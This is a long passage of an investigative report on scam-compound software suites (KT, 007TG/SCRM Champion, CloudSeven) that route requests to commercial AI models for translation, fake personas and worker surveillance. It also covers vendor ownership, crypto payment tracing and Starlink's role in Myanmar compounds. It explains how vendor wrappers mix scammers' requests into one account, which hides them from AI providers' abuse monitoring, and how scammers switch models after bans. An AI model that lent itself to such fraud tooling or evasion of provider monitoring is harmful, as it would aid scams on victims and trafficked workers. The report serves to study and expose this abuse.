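For each of these, CloudSeven has a wrapper, code that converts requests from CloudSeven's own format to the one the model's API expects, then converts the answer back. This lets the rest of the program treat all the models alike. Users can choose the model that suits a task, down to the version, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus. Di Girolamo points out that scammers who lose access to one company's models can easily switch to another's.

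The list of 20 companies' models does not show that any of them monitored trafficked workers. A separate executable file, which the main program calls, handles screen monitoring, and the analysts could not determine which models that file uses, "if any". They established that CloudSeven can call many models and that it takes screenshots, but they have not traced a screenshot to any particular model. The short summary by C4ADS treats the two findings as one, stating that CloudSeven integrates the models to generate reports on employees. Some model probably did produce such reports, since the vendor advertised AI reports, but there is no evidence that it was ChatGPT or Gemini.

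AP wrote that developers had used American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini, to build software that lets scammers work across languages, surveil workers and reach targets around the world. That is accurate for the suites as a whole, but the evidence linking surveillance to OpenAI is stronger for SCRM Champion than for CloudSeven.

The length of the list is also weak evidence of use. Developers can get ready-made connectors to dozens of AI services, so adding 20 takes little effort, and a connector doesn't work until someone supplies a paid account or a key for the service. 007TG and its customers may have used only two or three of the models.

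SCRM Champion also had monitoring features. The vendor claimed that it recorded workers' interactions and produced performance reports, which Di Girolamo thinks probably went through the OpenAI and Dify APIs. The performance reports included sentiment analysis, in which the software estimated targets' moods from their messages and tracked how their emotions shifted over a conversation. The report's executive summary attributes this feature to CloudSeven, but the detailed discussion, which cites the vendor's own announcement, attributes it to SCRM Champion.

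Call centres use the same technique to find out whether customers are getting annoyed. In a scam compound, a manager could use it to see whether a target was warming to the character, and so judge the worker long before any money arrived. Bosses who give workers four days to make someone fall in love could check a mood score more quickly than they could read hundreds of chats. Where supervisors beat people for poor results, a worker could be punished because a target replied coolly. All this is an inference from what the feature does, since nobody has produced a performance report from a compound.

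The evidence for automated monitoring at Tai Chang is even weaker. The AI Incident Database, citing the Associated Press, says KT monitors worker performance. But Di Girolamo's account of KT mentions only logs that overseers can read in Chinese, and the AP attributes performance tracking to the two suites together, so the database entry may have attributed one of 007TG's features to KT. Supervisors had electric batons, so they could enforce a quota without software that measured emotions.

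### Evidence of actual use

Code and advertisements show only what a program can do. The best evidence of how scammers use AI comes from OpenAI, which can read what people type into ChatGPT. It has described two networks that used the chatbot directly rather than through other software.

OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that probably originated in Cambodia. Their users generated short recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole that offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. This was a different fraud from pig-butchering, but the users mostly asked for translation, chiefly of conversational sentences between Chinese and other languages. KT's central feature is also translation, which makes it more likely that translation was the main use of AI in compounds that had KT too.

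The second network is the Cambodian one whose managers kept notes on workers' debts and fines. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) places it in or around Poipet, a town on the Thai border, but Help Net Security's report had placed it in Preah Sihanouk province. The network used ChatGPT for translation, fake personas and images, including a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. Di Girolamo describes no image-making feature in KT or SCRM Champion, so a compound would have needed another tool to make such images.

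The record-keeping in that network is a useful comparison with CloudSeven. The network's managers used a general chatbot to help control their workers, without a special monitoring product.

Some independent evidence also suggests that products like KT and 007TG are common. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes an August demonstration at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Eric Huber, who leads work on criminal adversaries at TD Bank, showed translation engines, reply generators and customer relationship systems for tracking victims, all from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Specialised criminal groups sell such tools ready-made and adapt them for each gang. C4ADS had found largely the same functions in KT and SCRM Champion.

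None of this evidence measures how much the software adds to a gang's takings. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) notes that payment records connect 007TG to scam networks but don't show how much of the networks' income was due to the software.

The two networks that OpenAI described had ChatGPT accounts, so OpenAI could read the users' requests together and recognise a fraud. A worker at Tai Chang didn't need a ChatGPT account. His requests would normally have reached OpenAI or Google under the account of whoever ran KT, mixed in with requests from KT's other customers.

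## Who sold the software and what the payments show

The firm that probably ran 007TG had offices, a chief executive and a public agreement with the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud. Nobody outside KT seems to know who runs it. Both businesses advertised openly, and honest exporters could buy the same products as scam bosses.

### A grey market

The vendors presented both products as tools for *chuhai*, a Chinese word that literally means "go overseas" and refers to companies expanding abroad. A Chinese firm that sells phone cases in Brazil, for example, needs translation, several messaging accounts and customer records. Di Girolamo points out that Chinese-run scam compounds are just as natural a market for these tools.

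AP describes a thriving grey market in technology that has lawful uses but that scammers widely exploit. Its evidence comes from blockchain analysis, Telegram channels that scammers use, and interviews with scammers from three countries, one of whom called 007TG a "one-stop shop". Because all this evidence starts from the criminal customers, it shows that scammers bought the software but can't show what share of the buyers they were.

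007TG ran at least 13 channels on Telegram, and the contact pages of all its tools led there. Customers had to open an account with BitSky, an affiliated social network for cryptocurrency users, before buying anything. KT also advertised on Telegram, where it showed people how to use the program. It took payment through Tron, a cryptocurrency platform.

Di Girolamo notes that more than half of the world's illegal cryptocurrency activity in 2024 went through Tron. That is a reason to look more closely at a vendor who uses Tron, but it is weak evidence that any one payment was illegal, because criminals could still be a small share of Tron's users.

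### HiSeven and 007TG

Di Girolamo concludes that 007TG was "likely one and the same" as HiSeven, a marketing and digital media company in Singapore. C4ADS says that naming a company in the report does not imply that it broke any law.

His case rests on records that the two businesses left online:

- The registration data for their websites named either HiSeven or 007TG's Malaysian founder. HiSeven's Malaysian branch was still the registered contact for CloudSeven's site in December 2025.
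- SCRM Champion's English website gave a HiSeven email address.
- Singapore's company register showed the same chief executive for HiSeven and BitSky.
- Text from HiSeven's main website appeared almost word for word on a subdomain of 007TG's site. Normally only the owner of a web address can create subdomains of it.

A shared web contractor could hardly explain the email address and the chief executive, though it might explain some of the registrations. Di Girolamo also found no company called 007TG in Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong, the four places where HiSeven appeared to have offices. Some other business must have employed the staff and signed the contracts, and HiSeven is the obvious candidate.

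One of HiSeven's subdomains advertised the 007TG suite in July 2025, and every link on the page opened a 007TG bot on Telegram or WhatsApp. By October the page required a login and described its owner as a property developer. Di Girolamo thinks changes like this may be attempts to hide the connection. He also mentions that HiSeven registered its main site through a proxy service that conceals the owner's name, but this is weaker evidence because many ordinary site owners do the same to avoid spam.

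HiSeven signed a memorandum of understanding with Alibaba Cloud in Kuala Lumpur, under which Alibaba Cloud provided it with AI-driven cloud services. Di Girolamo dates the memorandum to 2024, but the two company announcements he cites are from 28 February 2025. A photograph of the ceremony shows HiSeven's chief executive with two Alibaba Cloud executives. Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace carried SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. HiSeven also listed Tencent Cloud as a partner.

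None of this shows that Alibaba knew about 007TG. HiSeven does not seem to have mentioned its connection to 007TG on its website or social media accounts. Di Girolamo argues that the public company gave 007TG access to lawful partners while protecting it from scrutiny. But SCRM Champion's website linked to a 007TG bot for complaints, so a partner who checked the product carefully could have found the connection.

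### KT's missing company

KT's advertising names a Singapore company, KT Technology, as its operator. Di Girolamo searched Singapore's company register and found no such firm. The contact numbers on two of KT's websites are Hong Kong WhatsApp numbers.

KT advertises on at least six near-identical websites with testimonials from apparently satisfied users. The users' portraits come from LinkedIn profiles of people with other names and jobs, and the same face can appear under different names on different sites.

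The program itself gives no better clue to who developed it. A desktop application's properties normally name its developer and copyright holder. KT's properties instead list Electron Vite, a free tool for building such applications, and the tool's lead programmer. These are the default entries, which a developer is supposed to replace. Nothing suggests the programmer had any part in KT. Di Girolamo thinks KT's developers either forgot to change the entries or left them to stay anonymous.

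Forgetfulness could explain the properties page, and plenty of lawful businesses use fake testimonials. The lack of a registered company is harder to excuse, because a lawful exporter would usually want an invoice from a registered supplier and would want to know whom to sue if the software failed, while a scam boss needs neither. Still, an unregistered seller may only be avoiding tax, so KT's secrecy is poor evidence about who its customers were. The evidence that scammers used KT comes from Koorimannil's screenshot and C4ADS's interviews.

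### What TRM Labs found

A blockchain such as Tron's publicly records every cryptocurrency transfer between its wallets, but it identifies the wallets by strings of characters, not by their owners' names. Analysts can identify some owners, for instance from wallet addresses that victims paid or that appear in leaked files. If a scam network's wallet pays a vendor's wallet, the network was probably a customer.

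AP and FRONTLINE asked TRM Labs to look for such payments, and AP reported that scammers who bought the two suites took in tens of millions of dollars. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, wallet records link the 007TG suite to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. That figure very likely comes from TRM Labs' analysis. The entry does not name the company, but of the two reports it lists, only AP's deals with scammers' payments.

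The payments that connect 007TG to these networks run from April 2024 to December 2025. The entry gives those dates only for the payments, not for the $75 million the networks took in, so some of that money may have come in outside those 21 months. In its methodology, AP explains the device data in detail but not how TRM Labs matched wallets to owners, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the matches are.

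The $75 million is the income of 007TG's customers, and 007TG's own sales are unpublished. The total may include money that the software did nothing to bring in. If a network took $1 million a month both before and after buying 007TG, all its income would count towards the total, although the software had added nothing. The later months would look the same if the software had doubled the network's income from $500,000 a month.

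Comparing each network's income before and after its first payment would be more informative, but not conclusive. Networks probably buy more software when they are already growing, and they may take on more workers in the same month.

A payment to 007TG also does not prove that the buyer used AI. The suite included temporary phone numbers, virtual payment cards and internet addresses for hire, and a network could have bought only these and written every message by hand. An analyst would need 007TG's sales records as well as the blockchain to find out which products a network bought.

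The $75 million total is modest for this industry. It averages about $19 million for each of the four networks, while TRM Labs traced at least $800 million to the network behind Alice Lin's "Justin". The four may have been fairly small, or TRM Labs may have identified only some of their wallets, which is why the figure is a minimum. The AI Incident Database entry does not say which countries the four worked from, and Di Girolamo connects 007TG with scammers in the Philippines, so the $75 million may not have passed through Tai Chang or any other compound in Myanmar. No comparable total exists for KT.

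### The end of 007TG

007TG announced in December 2025 that hackers had compromised its servers and back-end system, that it could not restore normal service and that it was closing. Di Girolamo's source for the announcement is a 12 December blog post by RoxyBrowser, another software vendor. The post's headline was about how 007TG's customers could choose a safer alternative. HiSeven began closing its websites the same month, and both businesses shut their Telegram channels.

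Di Girolamo leaves the cause open, mentioning hacking and pressure from law enforcement as possibilities. HiSeven's disappearance is a reason to doubt that hacking was the only cause, because a company with offices in several countries could normally rebuild its servers, or at least keep its marketing business going.

But evidence from China gives the hacking story some support. In late 2025 the Chinese authorities seized the website of Haiwang SCRM, a similar tool, and replaced it with a report on their investigation. They concluded that a criminal group had built the platform illegally and had probably broken three articles of China's criminal law. After 007TG closed, C4ADS found pages on another vendor's site that advertised 007TG and SCRM Champion but gave Haiwang's address as the official one.

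The Chinese authorities also published text logs, which Di Girolamo says confirm that the people behind Haiwang had exchanged messages with 007TG's Telegram bots and could open SCRM Champion's administration page. They had probably also tried to take the platform offline by flooding it with traffic. He takes the connection as a sign that criminal groups under investigation in China may have dealt with 007TG. The logs also suggest that 007TG had at least one hostile competitor with some access to its systems, although flooding a server doesn't require such access, and any paying customer may have been able to open the administration page.

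007TG also closed at about the time Tudou Guarantee collapsed. Tudou was one of the marketplaces where scammers buy supplies, and transactions on its public Telegram groups had effectively stopped. Di Girolamo considers whether the "TG" in 007TG stood for Tudou Guarantee, but he could not confirm any direct link. The name is weak evidence of one, because "TG" is also a common abbreviation for Telegram, where 007TG sold its software.

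### Guarantee marketplaces

Guarantee marketplaces use escrow because a criminal who pays for stolen data and receives nothing cannot take the seller to court. The buyer sends cryptocurrency to the marketplace's operator, who releases it to the seller after delivery. If the two sides disagree, the operator decides who gets the money. The trading takes place in Telegram groups, where money launderers advertise alongside suppliers of tools and data.

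Everyone who trades on a marketplace has to trust its operator, so its closure disrupts many sellers at once. Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company that Di Girolamo cites, put Tudou's transactions at $12 billion before it wound down. 007TG depended less on such a marketplace than many sellers did, because it had its own channels and took payment through BitSky. If Tudou's collapse hurt 007TG, it probably did so by disrupting 007TG's customers.

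The trade continued in 2026 after 007TG and Tudou closed, though no one has published figures on where sellers went. Asia Times, a Hong Kong-based news site, describes Chinese criminal groups on Telegram, some with more than 300,000 members, that offer services ranging from designing phishing sites to collecting cash. Members buy, sell and advertise in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The specialist toolmakers Eric Huber described in his August talk, which Witts reported, were also still supplying scam gangs.

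How much scammers spend on AI is unknown. The largest relevant figure comes from TRM Labs, which calculated that Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks handled over $103 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from about $123 million in 2020. Most of these services move or hold other people's money, so the total reflects laundering more than software sales. Tudou's $12 billion is closer to a marketplace's turnover, but it also combines laundering with everything else sold there. AI sales could be a tiny part of either figure.

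### What the sellers knew

Most features of these products have an innocent use.

| Feature | Use in an ordinary business | Use in a scam compound |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts in one window | A sales team answers customers on several apps | One worker runs dozens of false profiles |
| A separate internet address for each account | An agency keeps its clients' accounts apart | The platform can't see that one group runs them all |
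| Temporary phone numbers | A developer tests a sign-up page | A gang opens fake accounts in bulk |
| Virtual payment cards | A company sets a limit for each advertising campaign | A gang spreads its spending over many cards |
| Screen monitoring | An employer checks on remote staff | A boss watches captives |
| Roleplay chatbot | A new salesperson practises difficult questions | A worker keeps up a false identity |

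These tools are more suspicious together than separately. An exporter might want two or three of them, but 007TG listed them all alongside products that helped customers avoid social media bans. Its vendors must have understood that many customers meant to break the platforms' rules. But spammers and sellers of counterfeit goods break those rules too, so the vendors could have understood this without knowing that their customers were defrauding people, let alone that captives were typing the messages.

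Advertisements could supply better evidence of what the vendors knew. Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* describes Chinese-language advertisements that promoted GPT-4 tools to scam bosses. They promised native-sounding translation and automatic replies that took account of the earlier conversation. A legitimate call centre might want both features, but the blog also quotes a description of one such program as able to take over conversations on Tinder and Bumble, which businesses rarely use for customer service. The blog doesn't identify that program as KT or 007TG, so the advertisements show what some sellers in this market offered but not what these two vendors knew.

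C4ADS is not quite consistent about how much its evidence proves. In the executive summary of the full report, it writes that the marketing of KT and 007TG "target[s] criminals", while the summary on its website adds "likely". In the body of the report, Di Girolamo is more careful, writing that developers "may be designing these tools to deliberately target scammers". His wording fits the evidence best. Messages between a vendor's staff and a customer who talked about targets or captives would settle the question. The logs from Haiwang's seized website are the closest evidence so far, but the 007TG side of those exchanges was a bot.

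## Starlink and the other internet carriers used by the compounds

KT needs an internet connection because the translation services and language models it uses run on remote servers. Until early 2025, the compounds near Myawaddy got much of their internet service from Thailand, over cables and mobile signals that crossed the border. Many then turned to Starlink, whose dishes connect to satellites and don't rely on cables or mobile masts that a government can shut off.

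A Starlink dish needs only about 100 watts of electricity, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. A diesel generator or a few solar panels can supply that, and Kinetz reports that solar panels had appeared at some compounds by the end of 2025. The signal travels by satellite to a ground station that may be in another country, so only SpaceX can easily turn the service off.

### From Thai cables to satellite dishes

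In February 2025, Thailand cut the electricity it supplied to the border compounds and restricted mobile and internet services from Thai towers, according to *The Monthly Roundup*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Arizona Digital Free Press reports that the measures covered five border areas and also stopped fuel supplies. Two weeks later, satellite images showed more than 1,000 Starlink dishes on the roofs of KK Park.

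Estimates put KK Park's workforce in the tens of thousands. If 20,000 people lived there, that was one dish for every 20 of them, which is plenty for text chats but less so for video calls. Installing all the dishes in that fortnight would have meant more than 70 a day, so some were probably already there. The Thai measures seem to have made Starlink, previously a backup, the main connection. California prosecutors had warned Starlink in July 2024 that scammers were using its service, and AFP reports that they got no response.

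In September 2025, AFP photographed KK Park from the Thai side of the river and flew a drone over it. The images showed nearly 80 Starlink dishes on a single roof. Starlink has no licence to operate in Myanmar, so someone must have smuggled the dishes in.

### The cut-off of 2,500 units

American politicians began pressing SpaceX before AFP published its pictures. *How Starlink Is Powering Scams That Target Americans* (Kantra, 2025) reported that Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, wrote to Musk in late July 2025 urging him to stop criminal networks from using Starlink to defraud Americans. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress, where Hassan is a leading member, has been investigating Starlink's role in the compounds since that month, according to Malay Mail (2025). Neither the letter nor the inquiry required SpaceX to disconnect any users.

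AFP published its investigation in mid-October. On 22 October, a SpaceX executive announced that the company had cut service to more than 2,500 Starlink devices, according to The Star's *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres* (2025). SpaceX described the devices as "in the vicinity of" suspected scam centres, so some may have belonged to neighbours.

The cut-off was incomplete. A worker held captive at the Hengsheng Park 4 compound told Kinetz that three of his company's Starlink units had stopped working after the announcement, but a fourth still worked. If SpaceX had blocked the whole site, the fourth should have stopped too. SpaceX more likely disabled units from a list, and the fourth either wasn't on it or came into use later. Another captive said Starlink was still running at Deko Park. AP gave SpaceX the locations of both compounds and got no reply.

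National figures from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, show how Starlink's use changed. Protos' *Starlink a lifeline for Myanmar scam compounds, report* gives Starlink's position just before the cut-off, and Infobae's *Cuatro días para enamorar a las víctimas* (2026) gives its most recent share.

| Date | Starlink among Myanmar's internet providers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
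| Before February 2025 | Too little traffic to be listed | AFP |
| Late April 2025 | 56th | AFP |
| Summer 2025 | First, with up to 14% of users | Malay Mail |
| October 2025 | Second, with 12.37% | Protos |
| 10 November 2025 | Under 7% | Malay Mail |
| 2026 | First, with over 19% | Infobae |

The share almost halved within weeks of the cut-off, which suggests that scammers made up a large part of Starlink's customers in Myanmar. But the army had raided KK Park and scattered its workers in the same week as the cut-off, which would have reduced the share even if SpaceX had done nothing.

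The percentages are also a poor guide to numbers of people. If Myanmar has about 30 million internet users, a fall from 12.37% to 7% would be about 1.6 million people, or more than 600 for each of the 2,500 units. But a senior Thai police official told AFP that the border compounds might hold up to 100,000 people in all. APNIC estimates the shares from advertisements it places online, so a building full of devices that load advertisements all day could appear to have far more users than it does. This may explain part of the gap, since some devices in the compounds were running advertising fraud.

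By 2026 Starlink's share was higher than before the cut-off. Some of that growth must have come from scammers who replaced their units, but ordinary people in Myanmar also use the service heavily, and APNIC's figures don't separate the two groups.

### How AP traced the connections

AP's device-connection data can separate them because it comes from particular compounds. When a phone app shows an advertisement, it typically sends the advertising network the phone's internet address and, if the owner allows it, location. Data brokers collect and sell these records. International Justice Mission obtained 202,013 of them for AP, from devices at Tai Chang, Deko Park, KK Park and a newer compound near Hpakalu.

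AP then worked out which company had provided each connection. Internet companies hold IP addresses in blocks, and Scamalytics, a fraud prevention company, has a database showing which company holds each block. AP looked up the addresses in that database and relied on it where results conflicted. AP also removed devices that Spur Intelligence, a cybersecurity company, had identified as running advertising fraud.

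US-registered companies carried roughly 40,000 of the connections, or one in five. No other country outside the region carried nearly as many, according to the Associated Press (AP), so companies in the region presumably carried most of the rest. Besides Starlink, the American companies AP named were Cogent Communications, AT&T, DigitalOcean and Oracle. It also named the Finnish company UpCloud and the Canadian company GlobalTeleHost because their US servers hosted high-risk traffic from the compounds. AP took its risk indicators from Scamalytics' scores and public blacklists, and cautions that they are not proof of fraud.

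Addresses belonging to Cogent, AT&T, DigitalOcean and Oracle probably appear because many of the devices were using a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy, which relays traffic through a computer somewhere else. These companies seem unlikely to serve phones in Kayin State directly, since Cogent sells long-distance capacity to other networks, AT&T mainly serves American homes and businesses, and DigitalOcean and Oracle rent out servers. If a phone at Tai Chang connected through a Starlink dish to a VPN on a server rented from Oracle, the advertising network would receive Oracle's address, and AP's method would attribute the connection to Oracle, not Starlink.

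The data therefore probably understates how much the compounds relied on Starlink. AP does not say in its methodology whether the one in five includes Starlink, which is also American. If it does, the other companies' share could be quite small.

Scammers have good reason to want an American internet address, because social media and dating companies can see where a user connects from. A woman who claims to work in Atlanta is less convincing if she logs in from Myanmar. 007TG's suite included internet addresses for rent. But many ordinary people in Myanmar also use VPNs, because the military has blocked Facebook since 2021.

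AP also examined the 25 compounds that had appeared or grown since the October 2025 crackdown, which lie deep inside Myanmar (Associated Press, *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people*, 2026). It found Starlink addresses at 13 of them in a second sample of device activity, which International Justice Mission supplied and which covered 1 March to 1 June 2026. The true number may be higher, because the sample would miss a dish if no phone near it shared its location or if everyone there used a VPN.

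### What a connection can prove

A record shows that a device at a certain place used a certain company's internet address, but not what the device was doing. The captive at Deko Park sent messages almost every day to a woman who was trying to help him escape. If the phones shared their locations, his pleas for help, messages to a scam target and a guard's football stream could all have produced the same kind of record.

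The sample is also skewed towards phones. Workers at Tai Chang used KT on computers, which rarely share precise coordinates, and captives often have little access to their own phones. The two men from Karnataka had their phones for an hour a day. Bosses, guards and cooks may well account for more of the records than the people typing messages to targets. The data also doesn't show whether a connection was used for KT, ChatGPT or any other program.

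A phone that loads 500 advertisements can produce as many records as 500 phones that load one each, so "one in five" refers to recorded connections, not people, devices or the amount of data.

Advertising fraud makes the device data even less reliable. Fraudsters use racks of phones, or software that imitates phones, to load advertisements that nobody sees and collect the advertisers' money. They can also fake a device's location. Spur may have missed some of this fraud. C4ADS (2025) used the same type of data to follow devices from four scam compounds during 2024, and also warned about falsified records and partial coverage.

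These problems make the percentages uncertain, and the true share for American companies could be a tenth or a third. They cast much less doubt on the basic finding that compounds use Starlink, because its addresses appeared at 13 separate sites, workers elsewhere describe using the service, and photographs show the dishes. The data can also be used to track individual devices. International Justice Mission found that some devices active in KK Park shortly before the raid were active at Hpakalu in January 2026, so at least some of the operation had moved there.

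The data can't show whether SpaceX's cut-off worked at the four compounds, because they cover months before and after October 2025 and AP published only one overall figure for American companies. A monthly count of Starlink addresses at each site would be more useful, though fewer phones at KK Park after the raid would distort it.

### What the companies can see and do

For *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), the Associated Press (AP) gave each company it named detailed data on where and when the connections occurred. The internet service providers replied that they can't see the content their networks carry or what users do online, and that this is deliberate, to protect privacy. All said they respond to valid abuse reports and cooperate with law enforcement. None would discuss specific customers, though several said they had taken action. Oracle said it was working with law enforcement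 on the material. UpCloud said AP's query had prompted an internal review and changes to how it assesses risk.

The claim about content is largely true because apps and websites now encrypt most of what they send. A company like Cogent, which carries traffic between other networks, can see the addresses at each end and how much data passes between them, but an encrypted message from Ella looks like anyone else's.

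Companies that rent out servers know more, because they have customers' account and payment details and receive complaints about particular addresses. AP checked addresses against blacklists, some of them public, and a server company could do the same for its own addresses every day. It could then ask a customer whose addresses draw many complaints for proof of identity, or stop renting to them. It would have to be careful, since hundreds of innocent people may share a VPN server with one scammer. UpCloud's review suggests that at least one company found it could do better without reading anyone's messages.

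Matthew Moynahan, who runs the cybersecurity company GetReal Security, told AP that internet service should be like clean water, with nothing harmful coming out of the tap. The comparison works better for fake trading websites than for romantic messages. A hosting company can inspect a public website that imitates a bank and take it down, but it can't check an encrypted conversation for dishonesty. A carrier that could read every message well enough to find the scams could also read its customers' other private messages.

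Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, attributes the inaction to money. He told the Associated Press that companies could identify the abuse and at least partly address it, but that this would cost something, while "the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". Companies may therefore have little financial reason to look hard for abuse, but it is unclear how much fraud they would stop by looking harder, because a scammer who loses a server at one company can rent another elsewhere.

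SpaceX can identify service to the compounds more easily than the other carriers can. Starlink needs a dish's location to serve it, so the company can tell that a dish is on a compound's roof without examining its traffic. Its October announcement described units by location, which confirms that it can use this information. The compounds are also few and conspicuous. AFP reports an estimated 27 around Myawaddy, and satellite images show new ones being built.

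SpaceX could refuse service within the boundaries of each compound and update the list of compounds every month. Scammers could respond by moving, or by putting the dish in a nearby village and running a cable to the compound. Either would take time, and the block would not affect most other users. SpaceX could also check customers' identities more strictly or limit how long a unit works outside the country where it is registered. Those rules are easier to apply across a whole country, but they would affect everyone who uses Starlink in Myanmar, because all the dishes there are smuggled.

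SpaceX has not publicly explained how it chooses which terminals to disconnect. It did not answer AP's detailed questions, but has said that it cooperates with law enforcement and wants the service to remain "a force for good". In May 2026 it took part in a US law-enforcement operation that included seizing satellite terminals.

### The restrictions of July 2026

SpaceX began cutting off many more Starlink units two days after AP published its investigation, though the timing doesn't prove that the article caused the cut-offs. Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access* cites local sources who say the cut-offs started on the morning of 2 July with automated emails to account holders. Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist, reports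 that SpaceX has told some aid workers in Myanmar that it is trying to disconnect the scam compounds under pressure from Washington.

The restrictions did affect some scammers. In August the Karen Information Center, a local news organisation, reported that compounds in DKBA territory south of Myawaddy had abandoned Starlink (*Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*, Burma News International). Service had become so slow in July that, according to one resident, a connection could barely support two phones even when the monthly fee was paid. The operators had bought the units on the black market for 100,000 to 300,000 baht each, compared with a normal price of about 30,000.

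Scammers responded to the restrictions by using fibre-optic cable. Local sources said that lines now run from Myawaddy through an active conflict zone, past the DKBA's headquarters, to compounds at the foot of Mount Mulayit. Some people there suspect that part of the route crosses Thai territory, but the Karen Information Center could not verify this. The report relies on unnamed sources and covers one area, so it does not show that compounds elsewhere gave up Starlink. AP's second sample cannot show whether they did, because it ends a month before the restrictions began.

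If the report is right, the scammers have gone back to cable connections, which a government can cut because they follow a fixed route and are supplied by someone in Myawaddy or Thailand. SpaceX's restrictions would then have left it to authorities who could have acted before to decide whether to cut off the compounds. Thailand has repeatedly promised to cut these connections, but the compounds are still online.

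Myanmar's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, told parliament on 31 July that foreigners had illegally imported Starlink and other equipment for the scam centres, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar leader says Starlink used by scam centres*. He also has a military reason to want Starlink gone, because the rebels fighting his government depend on it.

Many civilians in Myanmar also use Starlink. The military has shut down mobile phone service in much of the territory that rebels hold or contest, and the government in exile uses Starlink to run schools and hospitals there remotely. The New York Sun's *SpaceX’s Crackdown on Scammers Is Quietly Killing Burma’s Hospitals Too* reports that doctors at Spring Health Hospital in Karenni State, in the east of the country, noticed their signal weaken and then received a message that activity on their account had broken Starlink's rules, with no further explanation.

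Some communities also use the dishes for air-raid warnings. At Maw Chi, a tungsten mine that rebels captured from the military, people would take cover when an observer near an air base sent word that a fighter had taken off. A local rebel commander told The Economist that on 1 September a plane bombed the mine without warning, killing five people and injuring six. One of the Starlink terminals in the warning system had lost service, according to Internazionale. In November Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) reported that a military bombing in the Sagaing region had killed 11 people, and linked the lack of warnings in war zones to the growing scarcity of Starlink. A warning might not have saved everyone in either place.

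A separate rule is now having similar effects in Rakhine State, across the country from the Thai border. Since 17 August SpaceX has let customers use a unit for only 30 consecutive days outside the country where it is registered, according to the Burmese news organisation DVB (2026). After that they must move the account to the country they are in, which customers in Myanmar can't do because Starlink doesn't officially operate there. A local Starlink provider told DVB that more than 120 units in Rakhine had lost service since 18 November. He thought the 30-day rule was partly responsible, along with failed identity checks and transfers of units between owners.

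Losing a terminal hurts a village much more than it hurts a scam syndicate. Aid workers say a newly smuggled one can cost up to $8,500. Simon alone lost $800,000 to a Myanmar compound, enough to buy more than 90 terminals at that price. One Rakhine resident told DVB that losing the internet could make it harder for people there to receive money from abroad, trade or study.

On 17 July, 255 civil society organisations asked SpaceX in an open letter to target the scam syndicates and spare other users, according to Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*. That seems feasible for hospitals and schools willing to give SpaceX their location, but a clinic hiding from air strikes may not want to. The US State Department says it is trying to keep access open for legitimate users while it acts against the compounds. Aid organisations have heard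 rumours that the department keeps a list of approved users, but according to Internazionale nobody seems to know how to get on it.

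## Whether AI makes the fraud faster, more successful or less dependent on forced workers

A chatbot and an internet connection let a worker in Myanmar write to more people, in more languages, than he could alone. That doesn't necessarily make each target fall for the fraud sooner or pay more. Gangs could respond by seeking either more captives or fewer.

### The four-day deadline

Koorimannil's bosses ordered him to make a target fall in love within four days, but nobody has published figures on how often workers met that deadline. IBTimes UK reported that AI had shortened the fraud from weeks to days but gave no timings from before and after the compounds adopted AI.

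Most accounts describe a much slower fraud. Di Girolamo writes that scammers build trust over several weeks or months, and *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar range. The Star's *How 'pig butchering' romance scams siphon millions from Californians every year* (2024) describes a man who exchanged messages with "Jenny" from waking up to going to bed every day for four months.

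The figures of four days and four months may both be right, because they may measure different things. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from scam compounds, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The insiders said that workers make contact and win the target's trust, then pass the target to senior staff, who get the money. They said workers also drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep raising doubts.

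A short deadline would help bosses with this sorting, because workers could drop targets who hadn't written back warmly by the fourth day, leaving more time for the rest. The four days may therefore be the time allowed for finding out whether a target is promising, with weeks of conversation still to come before any large deposit. This would fit Koorimannil's records, since only a few per cent of his 50,000 targets can have stayed in touch for all four days.

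Managers can also demand a faster pace whether or not AI makes targets respond sooner. According to Witts, one of the programs that Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated in August records which stage of the fraud each target has reached and sets daily quotas for contacts. Workers who miss the quotas face punishment.

AI could plausibly speed up parts of the courtship. A worker who gets a fluent draft in seconds can answer a message in Polish before the target loses interest. But Koorimannil's bosses seem to have used any time saved to add chats. He had only a few minutes a day for each one, which could well slow a courtship.

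To test whether AI makes the fraud faster, researchers would need the dates of the first message, the first mention of investing and the first deposit in frauds from before and after a gang started using AI. Some researchers now collect part of this information by having AI play the target. Spokoyny and colleagues built Chatterbox, a system that keeps scammers talking over long periods. SC Media reports that a co-founder of BeeSafe AI told a Las Vegas conference in August that her team had used AI to track more than 1,000 conversations. The AI targets have no money to lose, so these chats can show when scammers bring up money but not when a real person would send it. Chats saved by real targets, such as Simon's hundreds of pages with "Emily", could supply the deposit dates.

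### An experiment with 22 volunteers

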